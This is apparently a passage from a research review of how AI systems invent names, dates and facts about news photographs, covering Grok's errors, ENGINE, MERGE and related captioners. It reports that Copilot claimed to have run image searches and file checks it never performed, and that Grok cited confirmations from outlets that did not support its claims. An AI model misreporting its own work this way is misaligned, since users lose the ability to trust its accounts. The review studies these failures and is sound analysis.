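Another photograph shows a girl begging for food in Gaza. The German broadcaster DW found that Grok had told users it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group near Mount Sinjar, Iraq, on 10 August 2014. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* found no matching picture, only a 2014 Reuters photograph of a Yazidi girl of similar age and appearance. Grok seems to have confused the two images and given the Gaza photograph the date and place of the Reuters one. It could have done this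 from memory, or after a web search returned the Reuters picture.

Some of Grok's wrong answers also changed from one reply to the next. In June 2025, users asked it about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Euronews (2025) reports that Grok first linked the video to a Houthi missile strike on Tel Aviv's airport, and within minutes to an Israeli strike on an airport in Tehran. Both answers included an exact date, although the video showed no real event.

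### When the false name comes from the web

On 14 December 2025, gunmen killed at least 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old bystander, took a gun from one of the attackers. Grok gave several false accounts of the pictures that circulated afterwards, and these errors did not all have the same cause.

In some cases Grok apparently failed to recognise the footage. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok described a verified clip of al Ahmed's struggle as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree, and suggested that the clip might be staged. It also misidentified another scene from the attack as footage of Tropical Cyclone Alfred, which had hit the Australian coast earlier that year. According to TNX Africa, Grok corrected the second error only after another user prompted it.

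Grok also identified al Ahmed in an image as Guy Gilboa-Dalal, an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* reproduces the post, in which Grok said that Gilboa-Dalal's family, the Times of Israel and CNN had confirmed the identification. This false evidence is especially persuasive. Those outlets may well have reported on Gilboa-Dalal's captivity, but no report about him could show that he was the man in a picture of al Ahmed. A web search may have given Grok accurate facts about the wrong man.

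Such an answer may name a source that does not support it. AAP FactCheck cites a March 2025 study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok-3's search tool cited news sources inaccurately 94% of the time. The study covered citations in general, so the figure does not apply directly to answers about photographs.

Grok got the name "Edward Crabtree" in another way, from a false online article. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) traces the name to a website set up on the day of the attack, where an article credited Crabtree with disarming the gunman. ARY News' *Grok falsely identifies hero of Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) reports that Grok then attributed the act to a 43-year-old "IT professional". Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that some users also pressed Grok for the hero's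 "real name" and fed it the false story.

Here Grok repeated false text from an article. Recognising al Ahmed's face would have prevented the error only if the model gave that recognition more weight than the article. Checking the website would have been more useful. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* describes how Marie-Laure Mathot of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF did this. She found that the supposed reporter's photograph changed each time the page reloaded, and she used a public lookup tool to find out when the web address was registered.

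The Gaza errors are harder to explain because the fact-checkers could see only Grok's answers, not how it produced them. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help, because if Grok still gave Amal Hussain's name, the error would have come from its training.

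## How does a news generator turn a photograph into a false story?

Grok's false answers about the Bondi Beach pictures were a few sentences long, and a whole article leaves far more room for invention. Since 2019, researchers have built article generators that start from a handful of fields, such as a headline, a date and a caption. ENGINE, the best-documented generator that also uses photographs, puts more of the right names into its articles than earlier systems did, but it invents much of what the named people did and said.

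### An article as a set of fields

Most language models treat a document as one continuous run of text. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, instead divided a news article into five fields. Their model, Grover, learned how likely any combination of them is:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the website that published the article, and it guides the style of the generated text. Grover works with text only. Its developers built it to study how propagandists might use language models and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from about 5,000 websites.

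To write a missing field, a program puts the fields the user supplied in a fixed order and adds a marker that opens the missing one. Grover then generates tokens until it produces the marker that closes the field. During training, the researchers randomly split each article's fields into two groups and sometimes dropped fields altogether, so Grover learned to write any field from whichever others were available. For example, a user can supply a domain, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Grover writes the body, then makes up an author, and can then replace the headline with one that fits the body better.

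Nothing in this procedure checks whether the headline is true. Grover treats it as given and writes a body that would plausibly follow it.

Specific details also come partly from chance. A model that always picks the likeliest next word tends to produce dull, repetitive articles. Zellers and colleagues made Grover's prose more natural by having it choose at random among the likeliest words whose probabilities add up to 96%. But if a sentence needs an expert's surname and the fields do not supply one, hundreds of surnames may be about equally plausible, and the model picks one of them at random.

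In *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020) used Grover to write new versions of New York Times stories from the GoodNews dataset, then paired them with the original photographs and captions. Grover had no access to the photographs, so the names in its articles could conflict with those in the captions. In one example, the article and the caption name different British prime ministers.

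### How ENGINE gets names from a photograph

ENGINE was an attempt to get the names right. Zhang, Gu and Plummer (2021), in *Show, Write, and Retrieve*, added a list of named entities to Grover's fields. The probability of an article then becomes:

p(article) = p(body | meta, entity) × p(meta, entity)

Here "meta" stands for fields such as the domain, date, title and caption, and "entity" for the list of names. The second factor is the probability of that combination of fields. When a user supplies the fields and a program supplies the list, both are fixed, so only the first factor affects what ENGINE writes. If the list contains the wrong names, ENGINE writes a likely body for those names.

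The list comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into vectors and measures how similar they are. ENGINE uses it in four steps:

1. The program spaCy collects candidate names from the articles in the dataset.
2. CLIP scores each candidate against the photograph.
3. The ten candidates with the highest scores go into the entity field.
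4. A tag after each name gives its category, such as person, organisation or date.

ENGINE also learned to write a tag after every name in the body, and a program deletes these tags from the finished article. The developers wanted the tags to help the model use each name appropriately. For instance, the model should predict "Curry" after "Stephen" in a basketball story.

ENGINE's main versions use the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 that processes only text. The part of the system that writes the article therefore never receives the photograph, and its only information about the picture is the caption and ten names. If the caption mentions only a man speaking, ENGINE cannot use the photograph to determine whether he is at a courthouse or a concert.

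The number of names is also fixed at ten, with no minimum score. One of the test articles, from the BBC, is about the decline of British wildlife, and its photograph shows a butterfly and no people. CLIP can still rank every candidate name against the photograph, and ten of them will rank highest. Suppose the best match for a photograph of a famous politician scores 0.32 and the best match for an empty harbour scores 0.19. ENGINE receives ten names in both cases, with no indication that the second list is mostly guesswork.

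A portrait of one person can match at most one person's name. Even when the right name is on the list of ten, the other nine entries are useful only if they belong to the story in some other way, for example as the person's employer or home town. CLIP scores each name separately, so the list can combine unrelated names, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

On GoodNews, CLIP's list contained about 30% of the named entities in the true article, compared with 23% for names taken from the caption. On VisualNews, where captions are often shorter, the figures were 31% and 7%. The paper does not report how many of the ten names were wrong. If an article had 20 different names, finding 30% of them would mean that six of the ten listed names were right and four were wrong.

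These results may also be better than a newsroom would get. The candidates came from articles in the dataset, and the paper's wording suggests that these included the articles ENGINE was supposed to write. For a new story, a previously unknown witness's name would not be on the candidate list unless someone added it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which spaCy extracted the list directly from the true article. This simulates a user who already knows every name the article should contain.

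### Why a better perplexity score is not a truer article

The main score for these systems is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the words of an article that a person wrote. The model reads the human text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. For an article of m tokens:

Perplexity = exp[−(sum of log p(token | fields, earlier tokens)) ÷ m]

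If a model gave every real token a probability of one in 12, its perplexity would be 12. A lower perplexity is better. The table shows results on GoodNews for models with 124 million parameters. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the real tokens, which equals one divided by the perplexity.

| Model | List of names | Perplexity | Average probability of the real token |
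|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | None | 23.8 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2, as released | None | 23.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2, tuned on GoodNews | None | 17.3 | 5.8% |
| ENGINE | Chosen by CLIP | 14.8 | 6.8% |
| ENGINE | Taken from the true article | 12.0 | 8.3% |

Names help a model predict an article. With the true names, this small version of ENGINE did slightly better than a tuned GPT-2 with 12 times as many parameters, which scored 12.6. But the gap between 17.3 and 14.8 is not due to CLIP alone, because ENGINE also received the photograph's caption and the tuned GPT-2 apparently did not.

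The score of 12.0 calls for even more caution because the list given to ENGINE includes names from the text it has to predict. A model that merely learned to assign higher probability to listed names would get a lower perplexity without any more information about the event.

A model with low perplexity can also write the opposite of the truth. Suppose the real article says that a designer "won" a contract, and a model gives "won" a probability of 30% and "lost" 40%. The perplexity for that token is 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3, which is far lower than any model's average in the table. But when the model writes its own article, it is more likely to write that the designer lost the contract.

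The model also always sees the human writer's previous words during the test, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. When it writes freely, a false statement in the first paragraph becomes part of the context for the second. Zellers and colleagues found that text sampled at random from Grover's full vocabulary became less like human text as it grew longer, as measured by Grover's own probabilities. Restricting the choice to the most likely words reduced this effect. Neither measurement shows how many statements were false.

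### The Basque designer

One published example shows how the three systems handle the same story. The story is titled "A Designer Unites the Basque Country" and dated June 2016, with the caption "Jean Louis Iratzoki checking the 3D scale model of a chair for Alki." The real New York Times article is about Iratzoki, a French industrial designer who works with the Basque furniture brand Alki.

The tuned GPT-2 wrote about Chris Burch and his wife, Susana, who leave the Basque region for New York and later move to Miami. By the middle, the article refers to two brothers who are about to part. Grover wrote about a "Ms. Madrid", a clothes designer and activist who went on hunger strike after someone attacked her in jail, and quoted a café interview with her. Neither article mentions Iratzoki, so anyone who reads the caption can tell something is wrong.

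ENGINE used Iratzoki's name, but little of what it wrote about him and his colleagues matches the real article:

| Subject | ENGINE's article | The real article |
|---|---|---|
| Jean Louis Iratzoki | An architect whose archives were the subject of an exhibition the year before | An industrial designer who won praise for a bioplastic chair at a fair the year before |
| Ander Lizaso | Designer for a label called Maison & Objet | Iratzoki's partner in a new design practice |
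| Maison & Objet | A fashionable label with founders in Belgium | The design fair where Iratzoki showed the chair |
| Alki | A city where Lizaso began his career | A furniture brand |

ENGINE also quoted Lizaso as saying, "He's the one name you know everywhere." Both the exhibition and the quotation are false evidence. The title and caption don't support them, and neither appears in the part of the real article that Zhang and colleagues reprint.

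The error about Alki shows how one wrong category tag can lead to several false statements about a person. According to Zhang and colleagues, ENGINE classified the brand as a city. The reader never sees the tag, but the article is consistent with it and describes Lizaso as working in Alki during a construction boom.

Lizaso and Maison & Objet appear in neither the title nor the caption. A photograph of Iratzoki with a model chair cannot show who his business partner is, so these names probably came from the entity list. They could also have come from the newspaper's summary of the article, which ENGINE receives for GoodNews stories but the example omits.

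### Real details in false sentences

The other published examples follow the same pattern. In each of them, ENGINE used a detail from the real article but attached it to the wrong fact:

| Story | The real article | ENGINE's article |
|---|---|---|
| The footballer Daniel Agger returns to Brondby | Agger joined Liverpool in 2006 and played more than 200 times | Agger left Liverpool in 2006, and Brondby has a squad of more than 200 |
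| British wildlife in decline | James Bullock was a co-researcher on the study | Bullock "was not involved with the research" |
| A court rules against Aereo, a streaming company | Mike Snider is the reporter | Snider is Aereo's chief executive and comments on the ruling |
| Obituary of James Holland, a cancer researcher | Holland died of respiratory failure, according to his son Steven | Holland died of a form of leukaemia, and Steven is his brother |

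The photograph for the Aereo story shows an iPhone, which gives CLIP no basis for selecting a reporter's name. ENGINE might have memorized Snider's name from other USA Today articles, but that would not explain why "2006", "more than 200" and many other details from the real articles also recur. SpaCy tags dates and numbers as well as names, so ENGINE most likely generated these examples using lists taken from the real articles.

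If so, the errors are more informative than if CLIP had supplied the wrong names, because the model made them with the best possible list. A list can include "Mike Snider" and "Aereo" but not the relationship between them. Snider could be the company's founder, its lawyer, a customer or a reporter covering the case. Business news often quotes chief executives, so giving Snider that role makes a fluent article. More names would not solve this problem and might make it worse by giving the model more pairs to connect.

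Entity recall would count "Mike Snider" as a success because the name appears in both articles. The examples show that an article can include correct names and still contain false evidence. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Zhang and colleagues chose them to demonstrate ENGINE's quality. Nobody has counted the false statements in a random sample of its articles.

### Do the right names make a false story more believable?

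When the article and the caption name the same man, readers lose the easiest clue that something is wrong. A search for Iratzoki would also confirm that he is a real designer who has worked with Alki, which could make the exhibition seem plausible. But a careful reader can check a real name. It is easier to find out that Snider does not run Aereo than to find out anything about "Ms. Madrid".

The study by Tan and colleagues suggests that a real photograph and caption can make a generated article harder to recognise. Without a picture, 68.8% of participants correctly said that a machine had written the article, compared with 42.7% of those who saw it with the original photograph and caption. However, the researchers had given the two groups different instructions, telling the first to look for inconsistencies between the article and its title. In another group, which saw examples of mismatches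 between articles and pictures before the test, 56.7% answered correctly. Comparing this group with the first is fairer and still shows a gap of 12 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of ENGINE. They took 50 stories from each dataset and had the largest versions of Grover, tuned GPT-2 and ENGINE write an article for each. Crowd workers saw the articles with their titles, pictures and captions, and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. The table shows how often they were right:

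| Generator | VisualNews | GoodNews |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 72.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-2, tuned | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| ENGINE | 67.6% | 70.4% |

ENGINE's articles were the hardest to identify in both datasets, but workers still recognised more than two thirds of them. The differences between generators were also small. Five workers judged each article, so if each figure covers only one generator's articles, it is based on 250 judgments, and ENGINE's advantage over GPT-2 on VisualNews comes to five judgments. With samples of that size, chance could easily produce a four-point gap between two equally convincing generators. But the order was the same in both datasets, which makes a real difference between ENGINE and Grover more likely.

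The tables give no separate figure for the human-written articles, which matters because a worker who labeled everything as generated would identify every generated article but also reject every real one. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people who saw real articles without pictures identified only 49.2% of them as human-written.

A more basic limitation is that the workers judged whether a person or a machine wrote each article, not whether it was true. Their instructions limited them to at most 60 to 90 seconds per article, too little time to look anything up. Some may have recognised a machine's clumsy style and still believed that Snider ran Aereo, while others may have distrusted an article they thought a person had written.

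In a study without images, Zellers and colleagues asked readers to rate the trustworthiness of propaganda. Articles written by people averaged 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's versions averaged 2.42. But the question was whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which mostly tests style. Grover's versions also fitted their headlines, dates and authors slightly less well than the originals did.

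No study has isolated the effect of correct names. ENGINE and GPT-2 differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their scores to measure it. A direct test would give readers the same false article with either the right name or an invented one and ask whether they believed specific claims.

### What is known about current models

ENGINE's small models write awkward prose by today's standards. Current vision-language models write much better, can process the photograph directly and can often search the web. *Enhancing Journalism with AI* (Anagnostopoulou, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2024) ruled out using language models to write news articles, partly because the models lacked information about current events. Web search weakens that objection, but it can also introduce false stories, as it may have done in some of Grok's answers.

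No published study appears to measure how often a current model invents facts when it writes a news article from a photograph and a few fields. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how vision-language models can detect fake news and lists the models' own hallucinations among the unsolved problems. Larger tests of current models on news photographs, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, cover captions rather than articles.

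The closest work from 2026 is Weibo26, a Chinese dataset that Shen, Qin and colleagues describe in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-VL to write short news texts based on real news photographs. Some texts had to preserve the original story's people, places, times and outcomes, while others had to contain deliberate errors. Three reviewers had to approve each text. If they rejected one, the researchers changed the instructions and tried again, or dropped it.

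Shen and colleagues do not report what share of the supposedly accurate texts failed the first review. That share would be a useful measure of unintended errors, but nobody can recover it from the finished dataset, which contains only approved texts. It would still be imperfect, because the original stories supplied the facts for the new texts, and a model working from a photograph alone would have much less information.

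Other researchers have used current methods to produce false stories on purpose. In *The Coherence Trap*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-VL a news photograph and a list of the people in it, and had it write a misleading text using those names. For some pictures, they first replaced a face and updated the list to match. In one example, the Irish politician Micheál Martin replaces Donald Trump in both the picture and the text. The earlier dataset *MiRAGeNews* (2024) used a similar method for captions, in which GPT-4 made up a harmful or misleading caption that kept every name from a real one.

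Both projects combined correct names with false claims to make the fakes convincing. This shows that a model can write such text on request, but not how often it would do so when asked for an accurate article. Neither project tested the assumption that matching names fool readers.

*WikiAutoGen* (2025) can write an encyclopedia-style article starting from an image alone. The system uses OpenAI models to gather information, propose an outline and revise the text. No benchmark existed for such articles, so its developers devised their own way to score how well the pictures suited the text. An encyclopedia entry about a landmark is much easier to write than a report on yesterday's event, because published sources already describe the landmark.

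The best evidence on news photographs comes from a test of short answers rather than full stories, published by Columbia Journalism Review in August 2025. Seven chatbots had to identify where and when ten press photographs were taken, and who took them. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. Newer models may well do better, but some of the mistakes show how one wrong detail can lead to a false story. Most of the chatbots mistook Pope Leo for one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and then worked out a date and a photographer to match. Grok saw the words "Venice Beach" on a shirt in a picture of floods in Valencia and placed the floods in Venice, Italy.

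Microsoft's Copilot attributed a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. It claimed to have searched with several image tools, analysed the file's hidden data and checked US copyright records. Copilot had invented these checks as well as the attribution. The file had no hidden data to analyse, because the researchers had uploaded a screenshot.

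Measuring invented details in full articles would require a record of what the evidence supports. *WikiVideo* (2025) provides one for articles based on videos. Annotators split the opening sections of Wikipedia articles into separate claims and marked which ones a video's images, sound or on-screen text supported. Experts then rewrote the sections to contain only those claims. The final dataset has 52 events and about eight videos per event, yet the rewritten articles average only 118 tokens. For six other events, the videos supported too little for a substantial article. Someone could build a similar dataset from news photographs, but a single picture would usually support fewer claims than a set of videos.

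*MARQUIS* (2026), a newer system, also works from videos. As in ENGINE, the part that writes the article doesn't receive the original images. Instead of a list of names, it receives claims, notes or answers to questions, each linked to its source video. These can include how a person is related to an event as well as the person's name. But if the extraction step misreads the video, the error can enter the article with a citation attached.

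## Does looking people up reduce invented names?

When neither the article nor the model's training supplies a person's name, a captioning system can look for it by comparing the face in the photograph with labelled portraits. MERGE, which You and colleagues published in March 2026, does this for news captions. It produces more of the names journalists used than earlier systems did, but it produces fewer wrong names only on some datasets and for some kinds of name.

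### From a face to a caption

MERGE relies on a knowledge base that its developers built in advance. They collected the names of people, places, buildings and other visible things from the GoodNews and NYTimes800k datasets. For each name, they took a picture from Wikipedia and up to five from Google Search, and added portraits from four public collections of celebrity faces. The base has about 489,000 entries and 2.2 million pictures, along with background facts from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. For example, the entry for the skier Ivica Kostelić lists Janica Kostelić as his sister and their father as his coach.

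To caption a photograph, MERGE goes through five steps:

1. A large vision-language model reads the photograph and the article and writes a draft caption.
2. Guided by the draft, the same model selects up to five sentences from the article. It also summarises the whole article in at most 100 words.
3. A face-recognition program turns each face into a vector and finds the most similar portrait in the base. If the picture has no faces, CLIP compares the whole picture with the stored ones.
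4. A language model extracts the relationships between the names in the selected sentences. MERGE combines these with the stored facts in a knowledge graph, a network in which names are points and relationships are links.
5. InstructBLIP, tuned on news captions, writes the final caption from the photograph and everything the earlier steps produced.

The draft affects which sentences the model picks. For an article about the 100-metre freestyle at the Beijing Olympics, the model picked three sentences about the winner, Bernard, covering how his race went, his time of 47.21 seconds and where his rivals finished. If the draft named the wrong swimmer, the model could pick sentences about that swimmer instead.

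Step 3 measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a face vector y and portrait vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, You and colleagues choose the portrait j* with the highest cosine:

cos(xⱼ, y) = (xⱼ · y) ÷ (‖xⱼ‖ × ‖y‖)

j* = argmaxⱼ cos(xⱼ, y)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real face vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the face in the photograph is (2, 1, 2) and the base holds three portraits. All four vectors have length 3, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 9:

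| Made-up portrait | Vector | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.89 |
| Bea | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 0.44 |
| Cara | (1, 2, −2) | 0 | 0.00 |

MERGE would pick Ana. If the base had no portrait of Ana, it would pick Bea, although 0.44 is a poor match.

### The nearest face always belongs to someone

Any search that ranks many faces by their similarity to one face returns a top match, even if the right person is not in the collection. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that such matches have led to wrongful arrests.

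MERGE's published settings include a threshold of 0.8, but it applies only to detecting faces in the picture. The settings include no minimum similarity for accepting a match, so a bodyguard standing behind a politician would get the name of whoever in the base looks most like him. InstructBLIP can still leave that name out of the caption, and it may have learned to do so from training on such lists. But it receives the names without their similarity scores, so it has no direct way to distinguish a match of 0.89 from one of 0.44.

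The obvious remedy is to require a minimum score for a match. With a minimum of 0.6, the search in the example would return nobody when Ana is missing, but it would also return nobody if a blurred picture of Ana scored only 0.55. A higher minimum prevents more false matches but also misses more true ones.

*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026), which matched face vectors to written names instead of portraits, gives an idea of how many correct names can be lost by screening out strangers. In its best-case setting, the top choice among 500 names was right 88.7% of the time when everyone in the test was on the list. In a test that also included strangers, 55.5% of the listed people were correctly named when the threshold was strict enough that only 1% of strangers were given a name. Allowing 10% of strangers to be given a name raised this to 83.7%.

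*Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025), which uses known faces to estimate when a picture was taken, rejects strangers in another way. It adds an "unknown" identity that fits every possible face equally well, and assigns a face to "unknown" unless some known person fits it better.

Bhatta and colleagues instead look at where the other pictures of the top match appear in the ranking. If the photograph shows Ana, her other portraits should also rank near the top, whereas Bea's should rank much lower if she came first only because of a similar expression or lighting. In one of their tests with mugshot-quality pictures, when a second picture of the top match ranked second, the chance that the person in the photograph was in the collection was about 85%. MERGE could use this check, since its base has nearly five pictures for each person it took from the news datasets. The check might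 work less well there, because pictures from a web search can carry the wrong name.

### Which parts of MERGE help?

You and colleagues added the parts separately to a tuned InstructBLIP to find out what each contributes. The table gives entity precision, then entity recall, in per cent. "Matching" is the search for similar faces or pictures.

| Version | GoodNews | NYTimes800k | Visual News |
|---|---|---|---|
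| Tuned InstructBLIP | 32.2 / 27.6 | 28.7 / 29.7 | 26.2 / 28.0 |
| With draft, selected sentences and summary | 30.8 / 29.3 | 30.2 / 31.8 | 27.3 / 29.6 |
| With matching | 33.7 / 31.0 | 30.5 / 34.8 | 29.7 / 25.2 |
| With knowledge graph | 28.9 / 30.9 | 27.8 / 32.6 | 27.1 / 29.0 |
| With matching and graph | 33.4 / 31.3 | 31.8 / 34.3 | 26.4 / 28.0 |
| Full MERGE | 32.9 / 31.9 | 31.9 / 36.0 | 29.9 / 29.5 |

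On GoodNews, the full system raised recall by more than four points but precision by only 0.7. On the other two datasets precision rose by more than three points. Precision is a share, though, so it can rise even while the number of unmatched names goes up. The next table uses the same calculation as for the captioners since 2019, this time per 100 named entities in the journalists' captions:

| Dataset | Matching names, tuned InstructBLIP → MERGE | Other names, tuned InstructBLIP → MERGE |
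|---|---|---|
| GoodNews | 28 → 32 | 58 → 65 |
| NYTimes800k | 30 → 36 | 74 → 77 |
| Visual News | 28 → 29 | 79 → 69 |

On GoodNews, MERGE added about four matching names and seven non-matching ones. Even on NYTimes800k, where precision rose by three points, the number of non-matching names grew slightly. It fell only on Visual News, by about an eighth. Not every non-matching name is invented, but the higher scores on the two New York Times datasets came from adding names, not from removing doubtful ones.

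On GoodNews, matching and the knowledge graph each raised the number of matching names by about three per 100 when added alone, but matching also brought in about three other names, while the graph brought in 18. This difference is not surprising, because a graph supplies relatives, employers and rivals who belong to the story but may not be in the picture. If the photograph shows Ivica Kostelić on a slope, for example, a graph may correctly link him to his father and sister, but their names would be wrong in the caption.

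The graph can also contain false relationships. In one example, the relationships extracted from a baseball article list the Tigers, a team, as a "member of" CBS Corporation, and the Cincinnati Reds, another team, as pitching for the American League. A captioning system that used such links could give someone the wrong employer.

The results on Visual News are harder to interpret. Matching alone raised precision but lowered recall by almost three points, and matching combined with the graph did no better than the tuned model. The full system had the highest precision, but the version with only the draft, selected sentences and summary had slightly higher recall. The developers list a single random seed for training, so repeated runs might change the smaller differences, including the 0.7 points of precision on GoodNews.

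### People's names

These totals include dates, places and organisations, which a portrait does little to identify. Separate figures for people are more encouraging. The next table compares MERGE with the best earlier system that has such figures, again per 100 people named in the journalists' captions:

| Dataset | Earlier system: matching / other | MERGE: matching / other |
|---|---|---|
| GoodNews | 30 / 59 | 43 / 46 |
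| NYTimes800k | 40 / 56 | 48 / 53 |
| Visual News | 28 / 58 | 39 / 60 |

On GoodNews, MERGE seems to have replaced wrong names with correct ones, as looking people up should do. The effect is small on NYTimes800k, and the number of other names did not decrease on Visual News.

The earlier systems in this comparison also used older caption models, and there are no separate figures for people from the tuned InstructBLIP without lookup, so part of the improvement may come from a better caption model. The choice of model clearly matters. When the developers replaced InstructBLIP with the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and kept the rest of MERGE, precision for all entities on Visual News rose from 29.9% to 41.2%, while recall fell by about one point. That cut the other names from 69 to 40 per 100, a much larger reduction than lookup had achieved. General models without news training did worse. GPT-4o, from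 2024, had a precision of 22.6% on a sample of 1,000 GoodNews photographs.

The GoodNews and NYTimes800k results may also overstate MERGE's performance, because its base contains names from those two datasets. To prevent leaks, the developers removed stored pictures that were nearly identical to training photographs (cosine similarity above 0.95), but they do not describe the same check for test photographs. If a web search for a person returned the picture used in the test, finding the name would be easy. Visual News is a cleaner test because it was not used to build the base, and overall recall rose by only 1.4 points there, compared with 4.3 and 6.4 on the other two. The smaller gain could also be because the base covers fewer of the people in British newspapers.

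Lookup does find some names that no article-based system could. The article that accompanies the still from *The Bridges of Madison County* does not mention Clint Eastwood, but MERGE named both him and Meryl Streep. Its caption places them "on the set" of the film "in 1995", while the journalist's caption has them in a scene from the film and gives 1995 in brackets after the title. MERGE presented the film's year as the date of the photograph. A portrait can establish who is in a picture, but it does not support a claim about when or where the picture was taken. A score based on names still counts the year as correct.

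### Matching faces to the article's names

An older method avoids portraits altogether. Qu, Tuytelaars and Moens (2023), in *Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning*, gave a captioner the vectors of the faces in a photograph and a list of the people named in the article. During training, the system learned to give the faces in a photograph a high score with the names in its own caption and a lower score with names from other captions. The score is an average over the faces:

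Score = average over faces of (highest match between the face and any name)

The list of names in training also includes a "no name" option, so a bystander's face does not have to match anyone. MERGE's face search has no such option.

On NYTimes800k, adding this part raised the precision of people's names from 32.9% to 37.1% and their recall from 29.4% to 33.2%. Qu and colleagues also split the photographs by whether they showed faces. In pictures with faces, recall rose from 31.2% to 36.1%, but precision fell slightly, from 42.3% to 41.8%. The overall gain in precision must therefore come from pictures without faces, where the system wrote fewer people's names. Writing fewer names also lowered recall, from 18.9% to 16.7%, in the one picture in nine that shows no face but has a caption naming someone.

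The faces thus helped the system decide whether to name anyone at least as much as they helped it choose the right person. Zhang and Wan's test with covered people suggested the same. The method can only choose from names in the article, so it could not have found Eastwood.

### Looking up the article

A system can also search for text about the photograph. The captioner from Nguyen and colleagues, built for a 2025 competition, receives a picture without its article and searches a news collection for the article. It compares the picture with stored ones, checks the closest candidates for matching details such as corners and edges, and takes the article that goes with the best match. On the hidden test set, the correct item ranked first 94.5% of the time.

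After finding the article, the system still has to choose the right names from it, as the captioners of 2019 to 2024 did, and its design makes this harder. InstructBLIP first describes the picture. A separate language model, which never receives the picture, then combines that description with parts of the article. Its prompt specifies 300 to 350 words, 70% of them from the article, and includes an instruction to mention specific names. If the description is only "a man in a suit", the prompt contains nothing to identify which man in the article he is. The developers acknowledge the risk of hallucination but measured only how similar the captions were to the image and to human captions, so the number of invented names is unknown.

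Often no copy of the picture is online. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) studied this case by removing every article that contained a test photograph. Its system searches about 89,000 articles from The New York Times and The Guardian for ones about the same place or event as the photograph. A language model first writes up to five captions for pictures that might illustrate each article, and the system compares the photograph with those captions. It then reranks the results by location and by groups of articles about the same place and period.

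NewsRECON estimates when and where a photograph was taken, not who is in it. Its first choice had the exact place for 30.0% of the test photographs and the exact date for 3.2%. Giving the top three articles to Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised its share of correct places from 32.5% to 35.5% and its share of correct dates from 3.2% to 4.8%.

These averages hide many changes in both directions. In a random sample of 50 photographs, the articles led the model to correct five wrong places and abandon six right ones. A captioner that took names from such articles would be even less reliable. Tonglet and colleagues checked 30 articles that their rules had paired with a photograph because the place and approximate date agreed. Only 11 were about the same event. The other 19 could contain accurate names of people who were not at the photographed event.

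### When the lookup supplies the error

*Negative Entity Suppression for Zero-Shot Captioning with Synthetic Images* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with everyday objects. IFCap, an earlier captioner, retrieves captions of similar scenes and uses them as hints. About 20% of the objects it hallucinated also appeared in the retrieved captions. It might have invented some of these anyway, so 20% is better read as an upper limit on the share that retrieval caused directly.

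Their own system, NES, is designed to filter the hints. For a picture of a motorcyclist on a road, a retrieved caption might mention cliffs. NES uses CLIP to compare the word "cliffs" with the picture and drops the word if the similarity is 0.2 or less. Because the retrieved sentence still influences the caption model, NES also weakens the parts of the model's internal representation that respond most to the dropped words.

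Lu and colleagues compared the systems on COCO, first after training on COCO's own captions and then after training on a different collection, Flickr30k:

| Captioner | Captions with a hallucinated object, trained on COCO | Captions with a hallucinated object, trained on Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| IFCap | 9.7% | 22.8% |
| NES | 8.1% | 12.1% |

Recall of real objects was slightly higher for NES in both cases, so it did not improve by mentioning less. The largest improvement came from better searching, not the filter. IFCap learns to retrieve captions by comparing text with text. NES trains with artificial images made from the captions, so it searches with an image in both training and use. That change alone cut the hallucination rate in the harder test from 22.8% to 8.4%, with recall about one point lower. The remaining parts recovered recall and made the captions more like human ones, but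 brought back some hallucinations. The weakening step raised the rate slightly, from 11.8% to 12.1%.

Names would be much harder to filter this way. CLIP was trained on many pictures of cliffs, but it has no basis for judging from a photo whether an unknown bystander is named "Edward Crabtree".

Developers also can't count on the caption model to ignore a bad search result. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave vision-language models misleading documents along with images. The models abandoned 34.8% to 71.4% of the answers they had got right without the false text. Two LLaVA models relied too heavily on the text, while InternVL3 relied more on the image, so a wrong name from a search could cause more errors in some models than in others.

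### Missing people, old portraits and privacy

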